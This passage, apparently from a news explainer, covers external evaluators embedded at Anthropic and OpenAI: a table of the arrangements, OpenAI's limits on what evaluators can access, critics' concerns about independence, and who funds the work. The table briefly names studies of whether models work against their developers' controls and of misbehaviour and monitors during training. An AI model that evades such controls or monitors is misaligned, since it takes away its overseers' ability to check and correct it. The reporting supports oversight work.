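| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessment across the company, with some information excluded | Access began in October |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Observing training, talking to staff and examining how models are built and used | Named as first embedded evaluator |
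| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' controls | Agreed, for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, with a test of monitors also planned | Agreed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Agreed, for six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Agreed |

OpenAI keeps much of the control over Apollo's access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. An outsider might find it hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld something for a permitted reason or because it was unfavourable.

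Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems they hadn't thought to ask about. In the same report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

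Apollo Research considers its right to publish such limits essential to the pilot. Publishing them lets readers tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But evaluators without legal powers have found flaws that OpenAI missed.

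It is also unsettled who will pay for the work of these evaluators, most of which are small nonprofits. CNBC quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian raising this question. Evaluators may hesitate to upset companies that pay them, and donors may never fund enough staff to examine every large training run. OpenAI says it wants Congress to require independent assessment. Lehane also announced OpenAI's support for two California bills, one to designate qualified assessors and another to set independence standards for AI auditors.
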